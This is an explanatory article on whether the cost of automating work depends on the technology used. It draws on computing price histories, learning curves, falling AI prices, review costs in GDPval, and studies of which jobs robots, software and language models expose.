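# Whether the cost of automating human work depends on the underlying technology

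## What it means for automation costs to depend on technology

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. Most kinds of work can be automated in more than one way. A firm that checks invoices can commission custom software for its own forms or pay for access to a large language model, a general-purpose system that its developer has trained on very large amounts of text. Physical work usually needs robots. A more speculative route is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but for decades AI forecasts have included guesses at the computing power it would take.

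If these routes to automation cost the same, or if their costs fell together, forecasters could track a single number, such as the price of computing, to work out when machines will become cheaper than human workers. Otherwise, they would also have to guess which technology will be used.

### Three questions about cost

"Automation costs depend on the technology" can mean that technical routes to automating the same work differ in cost at one date, that their costs fall at different rates, or that a route is cheap today because people invested in it earlier. Evidence for one of these claims may not establish the others, so separate terms are useful. A cost is technology-dependent if it differs between routes at the same date and for the same quality of work. It is technology-neutral if it is the same, or falls along the same curve, whichever route a firm takes. It is path-dependent if it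 depends on which routes received earlier investment and use.

Two ways of automating the same work can cost the same today but get cheaper at different rates. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI test falls 13-fold a year. They estimated that this decline is six times as fast as that of computing costs and 18 times as fast as that of lithium battery costs. A mobile robot needs batteries and motors as well as computing, so there is little reason to expect its cost to fall as fast as a language model's.

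Even among language models, the rate at which prices fall depends on the test used to measure it. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), averages over five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, in which prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.23-fold on a harder set. All of these estimates measure the price of answering test questions, which differs from the price of doing a job.

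Path dependence is easiest to see in a learning curve, which shows how a technology's unit cost falls as cumulative production grows. Engineers call the pattern Wright's law when the cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Suppose two routes to automation both start at $10 a task and get 20% cheaper with every doubling. Investors invest heavily in one, which goes through ten doublings and ends at $1.07 a task, while the other goes through only two and ends at $6.40. If they had favored the other route instead, the prices would be reversed. The two routes follow the same curve when cost is plotted against cumulative production, but quite different curves when it is plotted against time, so anyone asking whether costs fall "along a common curve" has to specify the horizontal axis.

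A cost can also be technology-dependent without being path-dependent. A shop can check its shelves with ceiling cameras or with a robot that drives down the aisles. The robot has to move its own weight, which wears out its wheels. If both kinds of equipment have stopped getting cheaper with further production, the remaining cost gap comes from moving that weight and replacing the wheels, and it would exist whichever technology engineers had developed first. We cannot distinguish this case from the one with the two learning curves using today's prices alone. We also need evidence on how each technology's cost responds to investment and whether an early lead keeps rival technologies out of the market.

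### The parts of an automation cost

The fixed cost, F, is what a firm must spend once to build or adapt a system, however many tasks the system then does. The running cost, c, is what each further task costs in computing, energy or service fees. A person may also have to review the output and correct it, at a cost of r per task. If a person doing the whole task costs h, automating N tasks pays when

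F + N(c + r) < N × h.

The break-even volume is F / (h − c − r). If c + r is at least h, automation does not break even at any volume.

Economists use versions of the same rule. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that pays for data and training in advance, pays for computing with each use, and keeps workers for whatever the system cannot do. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a producer gives a task to AI when computing, review and expected corrections together cost less than human work of the same accepted quality. The savings must then cover any fixed cost of integration.

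In a hypothetical example, a person paid $30 an hour takes one hour to do a task. Technology A costs $2,000 to set up, then $1 per task to run and $6 per task to review. Technology B costs $100,000 to set up, then $0.10 per task to run and $1.50 per task to review.

| Number of tasks | People | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1,500 | $2,350 | $100,080 |
| 1,000 | $30,000 | $9,000 | $101,600 |
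| 10,000 | $300,000 | $72,000 | $116,000 |
| 100,000 | $3,000,000 | $702,000 | $260,000 |

Which option is cheapest depends on how much work there is to do. People are cheapest below about 87 tasks, technology A from there to about 18,100, and technology B above that. The cost ratio, the machine's cost for a task divided by a human's cost for the same task, also depends on the number of tasks. For B, it falls from about 3.4 at 1,000 tasks to about 0.09 at 100,000.

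Damian Saccocio and Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, give the example of a camera system that spots spoiled ingredients. A factory that bakes more than 70 million loaves a year might well recover the fixed cost of building it, but a corner bakery would not. They also use fixed costs to explain an earlier finding that only 23% of the wages paid for visual tasks went to work that was worth automating at the prices of the time. General language models lower this fixed cost because a firm can pay for them by the token, a small unit of text.

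The relevant N can be the total across many firms. A business with 1,000 of the invented tasks would choose A, but a vendor that serves fifty such businesses has 50,000 tasks and would build B, at a total cost of $3.60 per task. Li and colleagues also find in their model that when many users share a system, more tasks become worth automating and a more accurate system becomes worth building.

### Review can cost more than the machine

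Reports of very cheap AI often count only c. *GDPval*, an OpenAI study by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), shows how much the other terms matter. Experts compared unlabeled deliverables from AI and human professionals on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. A professional needed 404 minutes per task on average, worth $361 at median wages. OpenAI's GPT-5 did the task for 1/474 of that, or about 76 cents.

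Reviewing the output, however, cost $86. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's 39% of the time, and for the other 61% the calculation includes the cost of a person redoing the whole task. The total is $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307, which reduces the saving from 474-fold to 1.18-fold. An older model, GPT-4o, cost about 7 cents a task but won 12.5% of comparisons. By the same formula, using it cost more than having the professional do the task without it, so comparing running costs alone would wrongly make GPT-4o look cheaper than GPT-5.

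The formula understates the models' savings by assuming that firms redo every losing deliverable from scratch. Raters most often described GPT-5's losing deliverables as acceptable but subpar, and few firms would start those over. However, the formula also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which makes the savings look larger. Both models are now old, and a model that wins more often needs less rework. But Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that if an expert checks each deliverable, review time alone would limit GPT-5's speedup to 3.6-fold even if every deliverable passed.

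Skipping the check means more errors to deal with later. Lijo gives the example of a tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. The tool saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with (18 divided by 0.03). A fair comparison between technologies therefore has to include the errors that get past the reviewer, or compare the technologies at equal quality.

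The cost of reviewing outputs also affects whether automation costs depend on the technology. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue from a theoretical model that the cost of automating falls exponentially, while human time limits how far the cost of verifying can fall. If they are right, review will come to make up most of the total cost whichever technology is used, and total costs could converge even where running costs still differ widely. The convergence would probably be incomplete, since some outputs are easier to check than others and some systems make fewer errors. In Lijo's model, each tenfold cut in the error rate saves the same amount of checking time, about 2.3 times the average time it takes to find an error, until errors are so rare that checking is no longer worthwhile.

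The balance between the terms varies a good deal with the work. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) puts human oversight at 70 to 75% of the variable cost of a bank's AI customer-service agent, and tokens at 20 to 25%. The figures come from McKinsey's own client work, so they are indicative at best. The balance can be very different in programming. Landymore's *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (2026) reports a remark by Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip company Nvidia, that computing costs Catanzaro's team far more than its employees do.

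### What "human-level" refers to

A machine reaches human-level automation when it does a stated task or job at least as well as a competent person. Estimates that don't specify the task or job are hard to use because results differ so much between short tasks and whole projects. Saccocio and Thompson report that experienced workers found the best models' output usable without changes on about two-thirds of short text-based tasks. The Remote Labor Index tests systems on whole freelance projects, such as an animated advertisement or a floor plan with renderings, and scores them on whether a paying client would accept the result. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best system when the index first appeared.

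The two tests differ in the kind of work as well as its size, so size cannot explain the whole gap, but the effect on cost is clear. The Center capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 a project, and 15.8% of projects succeeded, so the running cost was up to about $950 for each acceptable deliverable. That figure excludes the cost of paying reviewers to identify the acceptable ones.

A job involves more than completing such projects. GDPval's prompts give the model the full context for a task, which an employee often has to find. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues reduced that context. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation sets for an employee, although two of them led its index of benchmark scores. "All human work" also includes manual labour, so the cost of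 automating it would have to include robots or some other way of acting on the physical world.

A claim about automation costs also needs to state the required accuracy. Li and colleagues argue that going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy, which is why their model often favours automating part of a task and leaving the rest to people.

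The time horizon, a common measure of AI ability, needs care for the same reason. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A system with a ten-hour horizon at 50% is well short of what an employer expects from a competent person given ten hours. The measure also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for machines, but the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in its freelance projects.

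### Development costs, running costs and computing

Published estimates usually cover only one part of the break-even rule. The price of training a model is part of the fixed cost, F, and the price of an hour of machine work is part of the running cost, c. Comparing the two requires knowing the volume of work. Technology B's fixed cost of $100,000 adds $5.51 to each task if it does 18,148 tasks, and $0.10 if it does a million. Adding published estimates together can also count some costs twice. A vendor has to recover its development costs through its prices, so a customer's running cost may already include part of the vendor's fixed cost.

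The same confusion arises when estimates are given in units of computing. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is measured in FLOP and forms part of a fixed cost. An estimate of the FLOP/s needed to run an emulated brain concerns running cost, and leaves out what it would take to scan the brain and build the emulation.

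The cost of a given number of operations depends on the hardware. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents was growing 4.6-fold a year, while raw computing capacity was growing 2.6-fold. Epoch's measure of capacity to run agents also accounts for memory and communication between chips, so a FLOP count alone can be a misleading guide to running cost.

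Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, which is called algorithmic progress. Researchers often combine this with hardware in a single measure, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If new methods reach the same result with a tenth of the operations, 10^24 FLOP of physical compute counts as 10^25 FLOP of effective compute.

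A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data and its training compute. It is usually a power law with diminishing returns. If error fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.1, for instance, halving the error would take 1,024 times as much compute. Learning curves also slope downwards and flatten out, but they relate cost to everything the industry has produced so far, which is how past investment can affect today's price. A scaling law covers only the inputs to a single model, so two developers with the same methods and inputs should get about the same error even if one starts years later.

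## The price of computing through successive kinds of hardware

Arithmetic gives the longest record of how cost changes when one technology replaces another. Clerks did it by hand and then with mechanical calculators. Later machines used electrical relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and finally microprocessors, which put a whole processor on one integrated circuit. If the cost of a calculation followed a single curve through these changes, a forecaster could have predicted it without knowing which device would come next.

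### Nordhaus's series

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) compiled prices and speeds for 253 devices and compared them with pencil and paper. He measured speed relative to a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds.

No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several together into one index. For machines up to about 1944, he mainly measured the speed of addition. For later machines he used formulas that also count multiplication speed and memory, including one by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and then standard benchmark programs. An index linked this way could become badly inaccurate over a trillion-fold change, so a colleague checked it by having a personal computer do 100 billion multiplications, which took 60 seconds, and a trillion additions, which took 315 seconds.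 By this test the computer was about 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion by the index.

To convert speed into cost, Nordhaus charged each machine 10% a year in interest and 10% in depreciation, spread these annual charges over 2,000 hours of use, and added operating costs. A $10,000 machine would therefore cost $1 an hour before operating costs. A million units of computation done by hand took 278 hours and cost $458 in 2006 prices. By 2006 the same work cost about $0.00000000006, a seven-trillion-fold drop.

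Nearly all of that fall came after 1945. Nordhaus fitted a separate trend to each decade, and the table converts his logarithmic rates to ordinary percentages.

| Period | Main hardware | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Hand, mechanical and electromechanical calculation | 0.6% |
| 1945–1955 | Vacuum tubes | 36% |
| 1955–1965 | Vacuum tubes, then transistors | 35% |
| 1965–1975 | Transistors | 30% |
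| 1975–1985 | Transistors, then microprocessors | 19% |
| 1985–1995 | Microprocessors | 52% |
| 1995–2006 | Microprocessors | 46% |

The switch from tubes to transistors is the best evidence here for technology neutrality. The estimated changes in the price trend's slope in 1955 and 1965 are both smaller than their standard errors, so there is no sign that the switch altered the trend.

The two clear changes of slope came in 1945 and 1985. The first coincided with the move from mechanical to electronic machines. The second had no such cause, since the industry was already using microprocessors and kept using them. Nordhaus remarks that the gains of the last three decades came from improving one underlying design. The rate could thus stay the same when a new kind of hardware arrived and more than double when none did.

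### Kurzweil's claim that the trend outlives each technology

The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew a stronger conclusion from similar data in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He described Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the fifth stage of a longer trend, after electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He argued that each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off as it nears its physical limits. By then the demand for cheaper computing has drawn investment into a successor, so the trend continues. Kurzweil plotted 49 machines and concluded that the trend was speeding up. By his estimate, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by about 2000.

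Nordhaus's data support part of this. Costs were falling quickly well before Gordon Moore described the trend in chips in 1965, so the trend is not peculiar to integrated circuits. Someone in 1955 who knew nothing of microprocessors and extended the previous decade's rate of decline to 2006 would have forecast a fall of about 10 billion-fold. Nordhaus's fitted rates give a fall of about 31 billion-fold, so the forecast would have underestimated the fall by a factor of only about three, over half a century and two changes of hardware.

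That success involved some luck, because a slow decade and two fast ones roughly cancelled out. A forecaster in 1985 who extended the average rate since 1945 would have predicted a 2,100-fold fall in price by 2006. The fitted fall was about 1.35 million-fold, roughly 650 times as large. This forecaster would have been wrong despite having four times as much data and facing no change of technology.

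Kurzweil's curve fits the period before 1945 less well. Doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 would mean a 10,000-fold improvement, but Nordhaus's rates imply about 12-fold, nearly all of it after 1945. Nordhaus warns that the early figures are crude, with estimates for the same machine differing by up to a factor of three, but errors of that size can't explain a gap of more than 800-fold. Mechanical and electromechanical calculators were different technologies from pencil and paper, and for decades they brought no exponential fall in cost. The historical case for one curve is therefore much stronger for electronic computing than for computing in general.

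### A curve drawn through the winners

Selection is also a problem. A price series that tracks only the cheapest method at each date can hardly rise, because people can keep using the old method if the new one costs more. Nordhaus used a wider sample, but it included only devices with a recorded price and speed. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer designed in the nineteenth century, is missing because nobody built it in his lifetime. The data cover only technologies that people went on to develop and sell, so we don't know what mechanical computing would cost today if it had received the same investment as silicon.

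Two technologies can also cost much the same at one date and have very different futures. Nordhaus recounts a contest held in Tokyo in 1946 between a champion abacus user and the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in Japan. The abacus user took 75 seconds on average to add 50 numbers, and the calculator operator took 120. The abacus won four of the five contests, but its speed depended on the user's fingers, which engineers could not improve. (Ordinary users were far slower than the champion. Nordhaus estimates that the lowest Japanese licence required a speed only about 10% above that of written arithmetic.)

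The price of an operation varied even among microprocessor machines. In 2002, IBM's Blue Horizon supercomputer had a list price of about $30,000 per billion operations per second, about 34 times the price of the same speed in a Dell personal computer in 2004. Two years of falling prices explain a factor of about 3.4, which leaves a roughly tenfold gap. Buyers were presumably paying for the ability to run one very large calculation, which many separate personal computers could not do.

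### An operation is not a job

A fall in the price of operations reduces the cost of a job only to the extent that the job consists of operations. Nordhaus cites a Dell computer that cost $809 in late 2005, including $218 for the processor. If the processor had been free, the computer would still have cost $591, and its owner would still have needed software and someone to use it. The series leaves out both the cost of software and the improvements that software brought.

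Official statistics, which are meant to measure the price of the whole computer, show a much slower fall. The US government's index for personal computers fell by about 25% a year after inflation from 1990 to 2004, while Nordhaus's price of computer power fell by about 44% a year from 1990 to 2002. Over a decade, the first rate makes a computer 17 times cheaper, and the second makes computation over 300 times cheaper. Nordhaus attributes part of the gap to the computer's non-computing parts, whose prices fell more slowly, and part to official methods that priced components and features instead of measuring performance.

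Nordhaus's index also has a bias toward understating the fall in the price of computing, because a modern computer can do things that no number of clerks with adding machines could have done in time to be useful, such as simulating the weather. Nordhaus argues that an index based on today's mix of tasks would have fallen even faster. The right correction depends on the job, and for an office task that needs little computing, the operations-per-dollar curve overstates the savings.

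### Cost curves in other technologies

Computing might be exceptional, so it helps to look at many technologies. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares six proposed laws using cost and production data for 62 technologies, ranging from industrial chemicals to solar panels and computer memory. The two laws most relevant here are Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, and a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The paper tests each law by fitting it to the early part of a series, predicting the later part, and measuring the error, a method called hindcasting.

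Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind. The reason is that production itself tended to grow exponentially. If cost c depends on cumulative production x as

c = a × x^(−w),

and x grows at a steady rate g, then c falls at the steady rate w × g. Plotted against time, such a technology obeys Moore's law even if only production drives its cost. Suppose a technology gets 20% cheaper with each doubling. If production doubles every two years, the cost falls by 10.6% a year, but if production doubles every ten years, it falls by 2.2%.

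This limits what Nordhaus's series can show about path dependence. A steady fall in price could mean that computing was bound to get cheaper, or that buyers and investors kept expanding production at a steady rate. Under the first explanation, a neglected technology would get cheaper anyway, but under the second it would stay expensive, possibly for good if a rival has taken the market.

Nagy and colleagues also measured how quickly forecasts become less accurate. The square root of the logarithmic error grew roughly linearly with the forecasting horizon, at a typical rate of 2.5% a year.

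Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, turned Moore's law into a model that states its own uncertainty. The logarithm of cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock. A forecaster estimates the average from m past yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. If the shocks are independent and have standard deviation K, the variance of the forecast error is

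K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in estimating the trend. With shocks of 15% a year and 30 years of data, the standard deviation of a ten-year forecast error is about 0.55 in natural logarithms, or a factor of 1.7 in either direction. Shocks in the real data tend to carry over from one year to the next, so Farmer and Lafond widened the expected errors. When they tested the method on past data for 53 technologies, the forecast errors, once scaled for each technology's volatility, followed nearly the same distribution.

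One formula fits a wide range of technologies, but each needs its own average rate of cost decline. In Farmer and Lafond's data, costs fall about 2% a year for milk and about 40% for transistors. Over 20 years, those rates cut the cost of milk by a factor of 1.5 and the cost of transistors by a factor of more than 20,000. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not improved significantly, so the sample leaves out the least successful cases. The model also assumes a constant average rate, but the rate changed in Nordhaus's series.

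### The price of a fixed AI score

The widest gap in slopes so far is between language models and everything else. To estimate the 13-fold yearly fall mentioned earlier, Roodman and Bye found the cheapest way to reach a given score on each of five tests at successive dates over three years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents. The price fell by an average of 47% a quarter across the five tests.

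Their comparisons with other technologies are ratios of logarithmic rates. Converted back, they imply roughly the following.

| Technology | Fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed test score | 92% | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 47% | 13 months |
| Computing | 35% | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 13% | 5 years |
| Electricity (century to 1973) | 5% | 15 years |

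These figures cover very different periods. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that the computing data end in 2001 and that the AI figures before 2023 are extrapolations. The comparison therefore sets a few years of AI against about six decades of computing, including slow stretches. AI's logarithmic rate is about 3.5 times that of computing's fastest decade in Nordhaus's series, rather than six times.

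AI also depends on computing in a way that a battery does not. Language models run on chips, so cheaper chips make them cheaper. If computing were still getting cheaper at the rate in the table, that would account for about a sixth of the fall in AI prices in logarithmic terms. The rest would have to come from better methods, smaller models, more efficient use of chips, or lower profit margins. Margins matter because Epoch measured prices, not costs. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr objected that AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money, so part of the fall may come from a subsidy. Adding the losses to the price would raise the AI curve, but would make it fall more slowly only if the losses per unit of computing had grown relative to the price.

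In Epoch's five tests, prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. TechSpot notes that prices on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, barely moved between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. The rate of decline varies even more with how long ago models first reached a given score. The price of reaching that score falls 75-fold a year at first, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. An older Epoch AI estimate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance, and *The Price of Progress* put the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year.

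These figures, like Nordhaus's, track the cheapest option at each point. A firm gets the full 13-fold fall in price only if it keeps switching to the cheapest model, and each switch may require new testing and integration, which the price per question doesn't include.

### Moving tasks to machines that improve faster

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, connect these differences in slope to the decision to automate. In their model of the US economy, a worker or a machine can do any given task. Let w be the wage, r the rental price of a machine, and ψℓ and ψk the amounts of the task that a worker and a machine do per unit of time. A firm automates when

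r/ψk ≤ w/ψℓ,

that is, when the machine's cost per unit of output is no higher than the worker's.

If costs change smoothly, a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same for a task, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, as machines improve faster than workers. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machine productivity has grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity and other efficiency combined. If wages and rental prices stayed constant and workers did not improve, a task that costs the same by machine or by worker today would cost about 61% as much by machine as by worker after ten years, and 37% after twenty.

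They also asked what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines and workers improved as they actually did. Essentially all the growth in US private-sector productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Tasks complement one another in the model, so improving the machines on already automated tasks helps little while people still do the rest at the old pace.

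The estimates are very preliminary. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate what share of tasks firms had automated at each date, and they warn that the results could change when they find a better method.

The model treats different technologies much as a price series does. Farmers have tilled soil by hand, with an ox and plough, and with a GPS-guided tractor, and the model assumes they use the cheapest method at each date. A new method therefore counts as an improvement in ψk, whether engineers refined the old machine or replaced it with a different kind. That is reasonable for measuring past growth, but a forecaster cannot use it to predict which kind of machine will bring the next improvement or what developing it will cost.

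Jones and Tonetti's figures on computers also show why cheap computing doesn't make all work cheap. The share of private-sector income paid for computers and related equipment rose to about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, although firms now use far more computing power. As computing gets cheaper, the tasks that still need people or slower-improving machines make up more of the cost of the finished work.

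## Which jobs were automated as the technology changed

Unlike a price series, records of which jobs firms automated give some evidence of what work machines can do. If the cost of automating a job depended only on the job, the order of jobs from cheapest to most expensive to automate would be the same for every technology. Features that distinguished automated jobs in one decade, such as repetitive tasks, would still distinguish them after the machines had changed.

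A change in the order in which jobs were automated would be evidence that costs depend on the technology, unless the jobs themselves had also changed. An unchanged order would be weaker evidence that they don't, because one technology could cost twice as much as another for every job without affecting the order.

### Twenty years of expert reports

Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, looked for such a change in 832 US job types between 1999 and 2019. They measured automation with 1,505 expert reports from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. O*NET's question, which *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) reproduces, is "How automated is the job?" The five answers run from "not at all automated" (scored 0) to "completely automated" (scored 100).

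Pay, employment and two published measures of vulnerability to automation explained about 15% of the variance in these scores. The best 25 of 251 O*NET job features explained about 55%, and adding the earlier measures to them explained little more. The strongest predictor was whether equipment sets the pace of the work. According to Hanson's *Automation As Colonization Wave*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, experts also reported more automation in jobs with repeated tasks and controlled indoor conditions, and less in jobs that involve variety, creative thinking, mathematics or physical closeness to other people.

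The best predictive model did not change over the two decades. In a May 2025 note added to *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Hanson relayed Scholl's report that five more years of data had made little difference to the results.

This supports neutrality only to the extent that the machines changed, and they may not have changed much. Scholl and Hanson remark that the best predictors make sense in terms of traditional kinds of automation. Most of the period came before firms widely used machine learning, and all of it came before capable language models, so the test mostly compares conventional machines with slightly newer ones. Even if the five extra years run to 2024, they include only about two years after the release of ChatGPT.

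The strongest predictor, whether a machine sets the pace of the job, is also partly circular. A job paced by a machine is already partly automated, so this feature partly describes automation rather than explaining why it was cheap. The reports also don't include costs, so a score of 75 could reflect an inexpensive program or a very expensive factory.

The data on how automation changed over time are weaker still, with fewer than two reports per job on average. *Automation*, another Overcoming Bias post, quotes the paper's finding that average reported automation did not change significantly, along with its warning that experts' standards may have drifted. An office that seemed "highly automated" in 1999 might have seemed only "moderately automated" in 2019. If standards rose this way, automation could have increased greatly without affecting the scores.

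Using employment data for low-paid work over the same years, Aaronson and Phelan (2020), in *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets*, found that automation sped up after the financial crisis and spread to a broader set of jobs. Employment fell in both mental and manual routine work, while demand grew for jobs that involve dealing with people. This contradicts Scholl and Hanson more on the pace of automation than on which jobs were automated, since routine work was still the most vulnerable.

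### Jobs that came to suit the machines

The predictors of automation stayed the same, but job features shifted toward those associated with automation, enough to raise the predicted level of automation by about a third of a standard deviation. In the colonization post, Hanson explains this by comparing automation to settlers spreading across a continent. Land near existing settlements is worth clearing first because settlers there have neighbours to trade with. Settlement can therefore keep spreading for a long time without better farming tools.

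Tasks can also be neighbours, either because the same person does both or because one produces information or objects that the other uses. Once a firm automates one of them, the other's inputs tend to become more standardised and its setting more predictable, which makes it easier to automate. For instance, checking invoices is much cheaper to automate once suppliers send them as structured data instead of on paper.

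If Hanson is right, the cost of automating a task depends partly on which nearby tasks firms have already automated. This also makes it harder to tell why the predictors are stable. The same jobs could be easy to automate with different machines, or employers could have spent twenty years rearranging work around the machines they already had. In the second case, a new technology might look more expensive than it would if firms reorganised around it, because workplaces would still be set up for its predecessor.

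International evidence fits the idea that a task's surroundings affect whether firms can automate it. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to classify whether firms could feasibly automate 18,797 tasks in each of 124 economies. For tasks classed as automatable in the United States, 43% of the classifications for low-income countries were that automation was not feasible. The model's written explanations suggest that automation is easier where firms already have machinery, digital records and connected systems.

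The type of technology also varied with countries' income. Rule-based software was the main route for more than half of the automatable tasks in low-income countries, but only about a quarter in high-income ones. The share for physical machines was roughly 5% in low-income countries and 25% in high-income ones. A language model's judgements could reflect common beliefs about poor countries, so Garg and colleagues checked them against surveys of firms. In 11 of 12 countries, scores that varied by country predicted the sophistication of firms' technology better than fixed scores did. The comparison covers countries at one time, though, and does not show that automating one task causes firms to automate the next.

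### Patents for robots, software and AI

The best-known evidence that different machines suit different jobs comes from patents. Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, measured how much the text of a technology's patents overlaps with descriptions of workers' tasks. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) explains that, for AI, Webb took verb–object pairs from patent titles and from about 18,000 O*NET task descriptions. Webb then used a hierarchy of word meanings to group similar objects.

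For example, a hypothetical patent called "Method for sorting parcels" contains the pair "sort parcel", and the task "sort packages by destination" contains the pair "sort package". These match because parcels and packages belong to the same category. A task scores higher if its pairs make up a larger share of the pairs in the patents. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, with more weight on frequent and important tasks.

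Webb found that low-wage jobs were most exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to software and high-wage jobs to AI. If all three technologies ranked jobs the same way by cost to automate, they should not produce three different wage patterns. Scholl and Hanson could have missed this difference because O*NET records how automated a job is, but not which technology automated it. The predictors of overall automation can be stable even if robots and software each have their own.

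However, a matching patent shows only that someone sought legal protection for a similar function. The machine may work poorly or cost more than a worker. Steele and Cruz add that patents cover hardware inventions more than what general language models can do. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, object that Webb's robot scores reflect factory machines from past decades, which were programmed for structured, repetitive work.

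### Language models compared with earlier machines

Sartor and colleagues built a measure of how exposed occupations are to newer robots. They listed 16 capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over rough ground, and had a language model rate how closely each relates to 52 human abilities. An occupation's exposure is the average of these ratings, weighted by how much the occupation uses each ability. They compared this measure with an earlier index of exposure to language models, built in much the same way.

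The two indices ranked 22 job families in almost opposite orders (the rank correlation was −0.93, where −1 is an exact reversal). Construction and mining jobs were the most exposed to robots and the least exposed to language models, while computing and mathematical jobs were the most exposed to language models. Jobs with higher pay and education levels tended to be less exposed to robots and more exposed to language models.

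The method exaggerates the contrast. Both indices average over the same list of abilities, so an occupation with more weight on physical abilities must have less on mental ones. But experienced workers' judgements of language-model output show a similar contrast. Sartor and colleagues multiplied the share of tasks on which a model could save time by the share of its answers that workers accepted. The result was 12% of tasks in construction and 52% in computing. The answers came from 41 models released between 2023 and 2025, so the percentages are out of date, but the gap is large.

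Neither index measures cost, and Sartor and colleagues call theirs an upper bound on where robots could affect work. As with the visual tasks mentioned earlier, much of what is feasible may not be worth automating. Still, when one technology can do a task and another cannot, the difference in cost is extreme. No amount of money would let a language model lay bricks without a machine to move them, or a robot arm draft a contract without something like a language model.

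Comparisons with older forecasts also suggest that the jobs most exposed to automation have changed. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the risk of computerisation for 702 US occupations. They labelled 70 by hand, then extrapolated to the rest from nine features involving dexterity, creativity and social skill. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that jobs at higher risk on this measure give people less satisfaction and meaning, whereas higher exposure on a newer measure is weakly associated with more of both. Steele and Cruz found that exposure generally rises with salary on the measures published since 2020. These comparisons are less informative than Sartor and colleagues' because the method changed along with the technology.

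Records of AI use allow a rough comparison with Scholl and Hanson's predictors without forecasting. Creative thinking was associated with less automation before 2019, but in mid-2025 it was among the activities for which people most often used both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, according to Steele and Cruz. Other predictors matched the records better. People seldom used either system for negotiating or caring for others, and 15,229 of 17,659 O*NET tasks received no Claude queries in the week studied.

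Much of this use helped people with a task instead of replacing them. Businesses that connected Claude to their own software relied on it more heavily, and *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) classed 77% of their use as automation. The report also found that the tasks these businesses used Claude for most tended to cost more than the less common ones, and concluded that capability mattered more than price. Firms may therefore adopt a technology first for tasks where it is valuable, even if it would be cheaper to use elsewhere.

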